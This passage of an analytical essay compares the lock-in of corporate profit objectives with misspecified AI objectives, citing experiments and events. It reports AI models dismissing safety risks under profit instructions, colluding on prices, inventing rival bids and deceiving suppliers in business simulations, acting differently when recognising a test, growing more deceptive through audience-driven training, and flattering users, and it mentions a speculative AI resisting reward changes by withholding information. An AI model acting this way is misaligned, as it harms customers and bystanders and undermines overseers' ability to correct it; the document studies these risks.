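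| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Halfway through, the designers would have good reason to be pleased, because both the score and the overall value had risen. The same thing could happen to a company. In the 1980s, pressure to raise the share price eliminated some real waste, but this was weak evidence about what more pressure would do.

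The theorem supports premise 2 only indirectly, because companies don't meet all of its assumptions. Treating workers well can raise profits, so an omitted good sometimes helps the objective instead of competing with it. No company has the power to push its objective to the limit either. Many managers also prefer to avoid hard work, which agency theory treats as a cost but which protects people when the objective is wrong. If a manager told to maximize $x$ stops at 7 units, 3 are left for $y$ and the true value is about 4.6, whereas a perfectly diligent manager reduces the true value to zero.

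### The remedies, and how lock-in defeats one of them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the objective leaves out. Suppose the system starts with 3 units in $x$, 5 in $y$ and 2 unused. If it cannot change $y$, it can only put the unused units into $x$, which raises the true value from about 3.9 to 5. A cap on a factory's emissions works similarly. But somebody must know what to protect, and people often leave things out of an objective because they did not think of them.

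The other remedy is for a person to update the objective at regular intervals, so that the system pursues whatever matters most in the current state of the world. When $x$ is 9 and $y$ is 1, a little more $y$ is worth nine times as much as a little more $x$, so the person would switch the objective to $y$ and stop the system when the two were equal. People can in theory reach the best possible outcome by combining both remedies, so that each update trades off only a few attributes and holds the rest fixed.

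Updating the objective works only if the system does not waste resources, for example by destroying a great deal of $y$ for a trivial gain in $x$. If it might do that, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they try to change the objective.

Lock-in prevents the objective from being updated even when the AI system is perfectly cooperative. Suppose the people who choose the objective earn $1 million for each unit of $x$. When $x$ is 9 and $y$ is 1, everyone can see that an even split would be better. But an even split would reduce these people's income from $9 million to $5 million, so they keep the old objective. An executive with stock options has much the same incentive to oppose a goal that would lower the share price.

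In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one person sees the state of the world and can freely change the objective. According to premise 3, this does not describe companies, and according to premise 4, it will not always describe AI.

### Can people, prices and laws correct the objective?

One objection to premise 2 is that companies consist of people, who can refuse to do harm. This objection has some force. Employees leak documents, engineers refuse assignments, and some executives give up profit because they would be ashamed not to. A company is therefore a much weaker optimizer than the system in the theorem.

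Refusal is least effective when the person who refuses is easy to replace, as Stross thought employees were. Its effect also depends on who else has power. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Microsoft, a large investor, and OpenAI's employees got him reinstated. The employees refused to cooperate, but they used their power against the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

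Even if people restrain companies well, that gives little reason to expect restraint from AI. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes AI systems as having no self-interest or remorse, and warns that they may obey an instruction too well. If companies behave decently mainly because their employees have consciences, replacing those employees with software could remove the restraint. Good behavior would then depend largely on whether developers can train models to refuse harmful instructions, and whether customers will pay for models that do.

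Defenders of markets object more broadly to the first two premises. They argue that although shareholder value may leave out other people's interests, markets and the law make companies take many of those interests into account. A profit usually means that customers valued a product more than the resources that went into it. Competition makes companies pass some of their savings on to customers, and taxes and lawsuits can make them pay for the harm they do.

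Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the outcome of perfect and complete markets, which resemble Hart and Zingales's idealized economy, as a form of alignment. But people who start with little to trade count for little in that outcome, and some things, such as fair treatment, have no complete market. Correcting a harm also depends on somebody detecting it, which was unlikely in DuPont's case.

So markets and laws correct many faults, which makes premise 2 true of some harms and not of others. The objection doesn't settle whether equally good corrections will exist for AI. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or who pays if the agent cheats customers. Kolt argues that the usual remedies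 of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make many decisions very quickly, in ways nobody can interpret.

### Has the objective lasted because it works?

Hansmann and Kraakman would reject premise 3 because they think shareholder value has lasted on its merits. If they are right, companies have kept the best available objective despite its faults, and their history is not an example of people failing to correct a mistake. The argument could still rest on quarterly earnings targets, which are a smaller example than shareholder value but a clearer one of a known fault that persists.

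The same objection will apply to AI. A developer may keep an imperfect measure because every alternative is worse, and to outsiders this will look the same as lock-in. As with companies, the test is whether developers would switch if their competitors did too.

### Can't developers simply retrain the model?

AI is much easier to correct than corporate law or a stock market, which is probably the best objection to premise 4. A developer can change how it trains a model, test the new version and release it within months, and can also withdraw the old one, whereas nobody can edit the objective of every company.

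Changing a company's objective has been hard mainly because of incentives, not technical difficulty. A board can rewrite its chief executive's bonus plan in an afternoon. When it doesn't, the reason is usually that the change would hurt the people who decide, or that it is risky to change when other companies don't. A developer with a better training objective could face the same problem if the new model earned less or did worse on the tests that customers use to compare models.

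This suggests that developers are more likely to correct faults that hurt their customers than faults that hurt other people. Customers who get wrong answers complain or leave, which gives the developer a strong reason to retrain the model. The developer has much less reason to retrain a model that serves its customers well but harms other people. Similarly, pressure from shareholders got companies to give up unneeded aeroplanes but not PFOA.

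LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system starts with no values of its own, so it lacks the built-in conflict of interest between a manager and shareholders. Conflict arises because developers can't specify an objective completely, and because developers, users and bystanders want different things. A system can serve its owner perfectly and still be misaligned from a bystander's point of view, and retraining it doesn't settle whose view should count.

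*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) argues that correcting one system may not be enough, even when its developer wants to. In its story, companies adopt AI software that does managers' work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, and regulators can no longer follow what they are doing. People eventually realize that these companies are using up resources humans need, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

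Critch then changes the story so that software replaces engineers before managers, or so that banks automate as well, and the story ends the same way. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person. Similarly, if one company were shut down, the others would just take over its business. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each system.

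The weak point of Critch's story is that the companies still have owners. If each company's AI system did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to stop long before the air and water ran out. The story works only if competition is so strong that owners give up checking what their systems do, because every check slows the company down. That is possible, but owners also have a great deal to lose, and governments can impose the same checks on every company. The story is better read as an explanation of how lock-in could spread through an economy than as evidence that it will.

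Retraining might also fail because an advanced AI system could resist it, though this is more speculative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. They compare this to renegotiating a contract, where one party has to pay the other to accept new terms, and suggest that the system might have to be "bought out". Executives who hold valuable options pose a similar problem, but a company can at least dismiss them.

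### How AI could be harder to correct than a company

Speed is the most obvious difference. Suppose the 10 units are evenly split between $x$ and $y$, and a board reviews the split once a month. If a company moves one unit a month from $y$ to $x$, the split will be 6 and 4 at the first review, and the true value will have dropped only from 5 to 4.9. If an AI system moves one unit a day, the true value will be zero in five days. More frequent reviews would help, but only if the reviewers could understand what they saw in the time available.

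Copying also matters, because every copy of a model has the same faults. Companies have different managers who make different mistakes, so the more careful companies show what the careless ones could have done. With copies of one model, there may be no better example to compare them with. But copying also makes correction easier once somebody decides on it, because the developer can replace every copy it controls with the new version, though not the copies other people have downloaded.

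In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) worries about losing control of AI, a danger that companies have never posed. As Matteo Gatti explains in his Jotwell review of the article, corporate law gives somebody the right to decide what happens when the unexpected occurs, because no contract covers everything. If a factory turns out to be dangerous, for example, the board can close it. Tallarita asks what use this right would be if an AI system became uncontrollable.

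Tallarita also doubts that a company can protect itself from the profit motive by writing stricter rules. Its employees can move to a company without those rules, and investors will prefer companies whose rules allow more profit. He still wants AI companies to experiment with their boards, such as by appointing directors with more varied views. But Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that, in the long term, such reforms can't replace government control of catastrophic risks. He suggests legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation, which would bind every developer at once, so none would have to volunteer to go first.

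## AI systems given commercial objectives

A company can give an AI model an objective by stating it in a prompt, the written instructions the model receives with a task, or by training the model to score well on that objective. Anyone with access to a prompt can change it in seconds, but training changes the model itself, so its effects can persist even when a later prompt contains a different objective.

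Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot, today's language models have the information that a vase matters. Recent experiments test whether the models give such information enough weight when their objective is profit, sales or votes. The results are mainly evidence about the claim that AI shares the features that made shareholder value harmful.

### A profit instruction and ambiguous safety reports

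So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, gave eight models, each from a different developer, the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial the model read one of three reports and decided whether the board needed to hear about it. Each report contained a worrying sign and a company expert's reassurance:

- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters. The safety coordinator noted that the threshold for telling the board was five.
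- Seven of 12 near-accidents had happened on a shift that worked a fifth of the hours. The manager credited that shift's good reporting habits.
- A bathroom cleaner's average eye-irritation score fell exactly on the limit for a stricter label. The regulatory manager preferred the median, which was below the limit.

Every combination of model, report and prompt was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. In a third of the trials, the prompt contained no objective. In another third, it made profitability the primary objective and warned against both false alarms and missed risks. In the final third, it also described what each kind of error would cost.

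| | No objective | Profit | Profit, with costs described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Change in judgments that dismissed the risk | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

Out of 1,000 such reports, the board would hear about 744 without the profit instruction and 605 with it, and even a well-intentioned board can't correct dangers it doesn't know about.

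More than 99% of the models' written reasoning mentioned the risks in every condition, so the models did not simply overlook them. With the profit instruction, the proportion of reasoning that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. The proportion that used them to support raising the alarm, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit, fell from 56% to 46%.

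It is harder to say whether the models became worse at the job, because So chose reports on which a competent reviewer could reasonably decide either way. An assistant that sends three-quarters of them to the board may be too cautious. When the danger was unmistakable, every model raised the alarm whatever its instructions. The models also rated the same events as less severe under the profit instruction. This seems harder to defend, because a company's desire for profit doesn't make a workplace hazard less dangerous. But So acknowledges that the models may have taken "severity" to include the effect on the business.

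The instruction's effect also varied widely between models. It had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3, while OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks about 21 points more often. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it was allowed to reason for longer. The fault is therefore not inevitable even in these models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

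So then tried other objectives on four of the models, without the warnings about false alarms and missed risks:

| Objective in the prompt | Change in judgments that dismissed the risk |
|---|---|
| Growth | +9.7 points |
| Profit | +8.3 points |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

Naming stakeholders or safety beside the business goal apparently did little to restore caution, just as the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement had little visible effect. But 360 trials for each wording are too few to reliably distinguish 6.4 points from 8.3, and they don't quite rule out that the stakeholder wording had no effect.

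According to So, these results show more than obedience, because a model that merely followed instructions should have become more cautious when told to pursue safety. A simpler explanation is that the safety instruction may have added nothing, since every prompt already included company policies that required the model to report worrying safety trends to the board.

Other AI models judged the answers and could have introduced errors, but in a check of 100 answers they agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. A more serious limit is that each tested model saw only one document from an invented company. A real assistant might also have last year's accident records, or a colleague who had seen the machine.

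### Prices above the competitive level

A model's pricing decisions are easier to judge, because economists can calculate the price that competition should produce. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a market in which two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for rival sellers over 300 rounds. Each item cost $1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was $1.473. A single owner of both businesses would have charged $1.925.

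The study's demand formula shows why two sellers might keep prices high without ever communicating. Here is what each would earn in a round:

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.925 | $1.925 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| $1.60 | $1.925 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| $1.60 | $1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| $1.473 | $1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

If A cuts its price to $1.60, it earns more as long as B keeps charging $1.925. Once B matches the cut, both earn less than before. A seller that expects its rival to respond may therefore keep its price unchanged.

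The models' prompts told them to maximize profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices started within five cents of the competitive level, but averaged $1.669 over the 300 rounds, so customers paid about 13% more than they would have under competition. To measure how far the sellers had moved towards monopoly, the study compares their average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profit under competition, $\pi^N$, and under monopoly, $\pi^M$:

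$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N} = \frac{27.36-22.30}{33.75-22.30} \approx 0.44.$$

The sellers captured 44% of the extra profit available from a monopoly. Agreeing to fix prices is illegal in most major economies, but reaching the same prices without an agreement usually is not. The objective produced what the sellers' owners wanted, but it is misspecified from the customers' point of view.

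Telling the models to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90 and reduced profits, leaving both customers and sellers worse off. This looks more like confusion than profit-seeking, and the same instruction worked better on GPT-5.4, a more capable model. When another copy of the DeepSeek model acted as a regulator and imposed fines, the average price was $1.641, almost the same as without fines.

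Fish and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on pricing by language models, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Later work shows that whether models keep prices high depends heavily on how a company sets them up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Models that saw the full price history and chose a new price each round could keep prices high. Models that received only summaries, and periodically issued a range of prices with a probability for each, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

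Real sellers will also use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that one participant can set the price level in a mixed market, and that the models most inclined to raise prices get the smallest share of the extra profit. A company whose model keeps prices high for everyone else might therefore want to replace it, which could lower prices again.

All of this happened in simplified markets with few sellers. Real markets have changing costs and new competitors, which make high prices harder to maintain, but they also have stable groups of rivals who watch each other for years. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that there is little public data on companies using language models for pricing because the practice is so recent.

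### Running a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and some customers demand refunds. In a second version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

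Some models have made money in ways that would get a human manager into trouble. Claude Opus 5 reached an average of $11,182, a record at the time, while making up rival bids in negotiations with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

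Developers can evidently change this kind of conduct between versions, and they don't always have to give up profit to do it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but also earned less, which suggests a trade-off between honesty and profit. In September 2026, however, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 without fixing prices, well above what Opus 5 had earned. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded, though all of them deceived suppliers. Deception didn't guarantee success, since only GPT-6 Sol beat Opus 5.

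A model may also recognize that these simulations are tests. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as parts of a test. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. If a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, its good conduct there is weak evidence that it would behave well in a real business. Bad conduct is weak evidence too, since cheating an imaginary supplier harms nobody.

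Andon Labs has since run a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Measuring profit over three days favors a business that does almost nothing, because money spent on finding customers reduces profit immediately and may take weeks to pay off. Quarterly earnings have the same problem with spending that takes longer than a quarter to pay off.

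### Training on an audience's choices

In all these experiments, the models received their commercial objective as an instruction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou kept the majority's favourite and trained the model to produce more text like it. A second method also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. Neither method rewarded false claims, and El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for problems in texts about products,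 candidates and news stories that had not appeared in training.

The rates before and after training by the first method were:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
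| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

Most of the rates rose, but from low starting points. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 15. The largest relative increase, 189%, came from the second method, which raised disinformation in Qwen's posts from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case the model changed a death toll from 78 to 80. Even small rates would matter if a company published millions of such posts.

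Success and dishonesty are less closely linked than El and Zou suggest when they describe a bargain in which models become more successful but less honest. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose after training, although the trained version won barely more than half its contests against the original. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell, to 5.5% under the second method. Perhaps accuracy sometimes helps a post succeed, just as treating workers well sometimes raises profit.

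The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism again increased, by an average of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The populism result is the most open to dispute, because a politician may use populist language to express what voters sincerely believe.

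In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's 56.2% of the time. They read only the descriptions and could not inspect the products. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product information did not mention the material. A customer who buys the case and finds it is hard plastic can return it and leave an angry review, and a seller who trained the model on returns as well as initial choices would discourage such claims. This correction would work less well for a false story about a bombing abroad, which most readers cannot check.

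### When the market does the selecting

Competition can also spread an objective that nobody has put into a prompt or a training process. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had a slightly different prompt. Each received 100 units of money per answer, and when one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

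One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. At first, agents in the second market used an average of 309 tokens per answer, for a net loss of 209 units a round. At that rate, an agent starting with 1,000 units would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. Yet no agent had information about the payment rules or its own results. Prompts that led to short answers survived, and short answers were usually wrong because the model hadn't worked through the sum. In a comparison group where Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy did not fall.

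This result is a counterexample to Fama and Jensen's assumption about which organizations survive. The survivors in the second market gave customers wrong answers cheaply, because any answer earned the same payment. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the experiment is a better model of cases like the nursing homes, where the buyer can't easily judge quality.

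### Would these objectives be hard to replace?

None of these experiments tests whether a commercial objective becomes locked in. El and Zou could return to the original models, and So could remove the profit instruction by starting another trial. Nobody in the experiments stood to lose money from either change.

Suppose two rival shops both use El and Zou's trained Llama to write product descriptions, and divide the customers equally. If one returns to the original model, its descriptions will win only about 44% of comparisons, judging by the test on real people. If both return, they divide the customers equally again, and the customers read slightly fewer false claims. Each shop might support a rule that bound them both, yet refuse to switch back first. A shop could avoid this problem if it could train a model to be equally persuasive without the false claims. El and Zou suggest checking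 for misconduct during training to make this possible.

Researchers could run a simple test of part of the question in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. After 25 rounds of charging for tokens, they could start fining agents for mistakes and measure how quickly accuracy recovers. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving prompts descended from a single original, so there might be little variety left to select from. Even a quick recovery would not show what companies would do, because the researchers set the payment rule and had no income that depended on keeping it.

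## The measures and company structures behind AI development

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, AI companies can lose money by dropping a measure, because a high score on a well-known test can bring them customers and investors. They might be locked into particular technical measures, as many companies are to quarterly earnings targets. Or they might be free to change any technical measure but still have to choose ones that make money.

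### How test scores came to steer research

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split between training and testing, a scoring method, and a public ranking called a leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, models identify handwritten digits, and their score is the percentage they get right on images they did not train on.

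Benchmarks became normal largely because DARPA, the American military's research agency, insisted on them. It had the money and authority to make competing teams work on the same task and accept the same scoring. This helped move AI research from programs with hand-written rules towards machine learning.

According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson noticed that several established methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded rapidly after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning underlies today's language models, and developers can raise its scores fairly reliably by adding data and computing power. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the other methods' decline. They argue that if researchers can publish in the best venues only by setting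 a record for accuracy, slightly improving a proven method is safer than trying a new idea.

Someone who thinks deep learning succeeded on merit could accept most of this history, much as Hansmann and Kraakman accept that nearly every country moved towards shareholder value. Deep learning did recognize images and translate text better than competing methods. But accuracy scores leave out some of the drawbacks Koch mentions, such as energy use and breaches of privacy, so a slightly less accurate method that was much cheaper to run would have looked like a failure.

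*Position* (2026) argues that machine learning research should centre on ideas. It criticises the field for still often judging work by benchmark scores, even though the choice of benchmark can affect which model ranks first more than the quality of the method does.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Some rankings measure approval instead of accuracy. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they find more helpful, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated $d$ points above another should win a comparison with probability

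$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a true rating of 1,300, and luck in the voting gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 15 points. If the company publishes only the highest of its ten scores, that score will average about 1,323, while a rival that submits one equally good version will average 1,300.

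In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of such a gain can be real, because versions differ in quality, and testing several is a sensible way to develop a product. But the researchers also submitted their own models to the site and found that a company could gain an advantage even with identical or nearly identical versions, so the ranking partly measures how many attempts a company gets.

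### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several measures at once, which it calls reward signals. These include whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

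Some invented scores show how a useful signal can do this. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9:

| Answer | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | **7.4** | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6.6 | **7.5** |

Training favours the flattering answer once the ratings count for more than a third of the total.

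Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. These results and those of its automated tests were good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the trial users liked the model. The company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests checked for it. Since user ratings had helped to train the model, a trial that relied on similar ratings was unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoyed.

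OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI corrected the model within a week, which is strong evidence that developers can replace a faulty model quickly. But it kept using ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when trial users liked the model. Both changes are sensible repairs to a proxy, much like making an executive wait longer to sell shares.

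The flattery was also easy to correct in one respect, because it was obvious and harmed OpenAI's own users. OpenAI would have had less reason to correct a milder version that kept people coming back with few of them noticing.

### Retiring a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers soon routinely reported their scores when they released new models. OpenAI also used it to track dangerous capabilities. These uses made it a good candidate for a technical measure that might become locked in.

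Yet in February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI also examined 27.6% of the problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%, unless its solutions happened to pass the faulty tests. A model that remembered the official solutions could score higher. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but it was no longer clear what a further rise would mean.

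OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI did not need its rivals' agreement to stop, and has suffered no obvious penalty. SWE-bench Verified therefore does not meet the most important criteria for lock-in.

Benchmarks are easy for AI developers to abandon. They become less useful as scores approach the maximum, because customers can no longer use them to tell which model is better. Share prices don't have this problem because they have no maximum.

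Newer tests are meant to measure something closer to what programmers want. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. The study covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, but its result is plausible because working code can still be hard for others to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them.

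Within weeks, Anthropic was comparing its new model with rivals on FrontierCode, which had already begun to replace the old test in advertising. Individual benchmarks are easy to replace, but companies have kept competing on benchmarks after every replacement so far. This may be because buyers need some way to compare models, which would be a good reason to keep competing on them.

### Three companies with similar missions

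Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their purpose as benefiting humanity, but the companies behind these statements have different legal structures:

| | Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation |
| Who elects most directors | Shareholders | The nonprofit | A trust with no financial interest in the company |
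| Can the public buy shares? | Yes | Not yet | Yes, since November 2026 |

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares the three and concludes that they all follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest." She attributes this to the high cost of developing AI, which forces every company to keep raising money, whatever its charter requires.

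Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet can help test whether legal form matters a great deal, since if it does, the first two should behave noticeably differently from the third. But three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers and staff. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a profitable product that a company released than about one it decided not to build. And a company that believes it needs money to make AI safer can describe almost any profitable decision as serving its mission, which makes it hard to tell which objective guided the decision.

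### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a for-profit business that capped investors' returns, though the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, notes that the size of the cap was not transparent. OpenAI's charter also contained a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to developing human-level AI, and to help it instead. Few companies have made such a promise, and OpenAI has not yet had to act on it.

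The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to increase profits, so they could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 against investors' wishes. TIME reports that the employees who helped reverse the decision held valuable shares in the company. AI companies have tried to protect their missions by limiting shareholders' power, but the *Harvard Law Review* article *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that other groups around a private company may threaten its mission more.

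In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed to do this to attract investment. Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers signed a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, according to Weiss (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation but left the nonprofit in control.

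The new charter is stricter on safety than the law requires. According to *Famous quotes* (2026), a blog that summarizes research on the subject, directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. Yet OpenAI also removed safety from its mission statement, along with a commitment to being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University interprets this as a sign that profit now comes first. The stated objective has certainly changed, but the mission statement binds the directors much less than the charter does.

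Elon Musk's lawsuit against the conversion might have clarified how much these commitments are worth. *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) predicted that it would be a critical test. But in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

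OpenAI's delay in selling shares to the public suits both safety and the company's finances, so it is weak evidence about either motive. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because "everything happening with safety" made it a bad time (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). That reason appears to put the company's mission before its investors, who had put in more than $180 billion. But Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wonders whether it is easier to talk about future catastrophes than about present problems. OpenAI has since cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors showed less interest than it expected. It now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027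 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Anthropic's trust and its new share price

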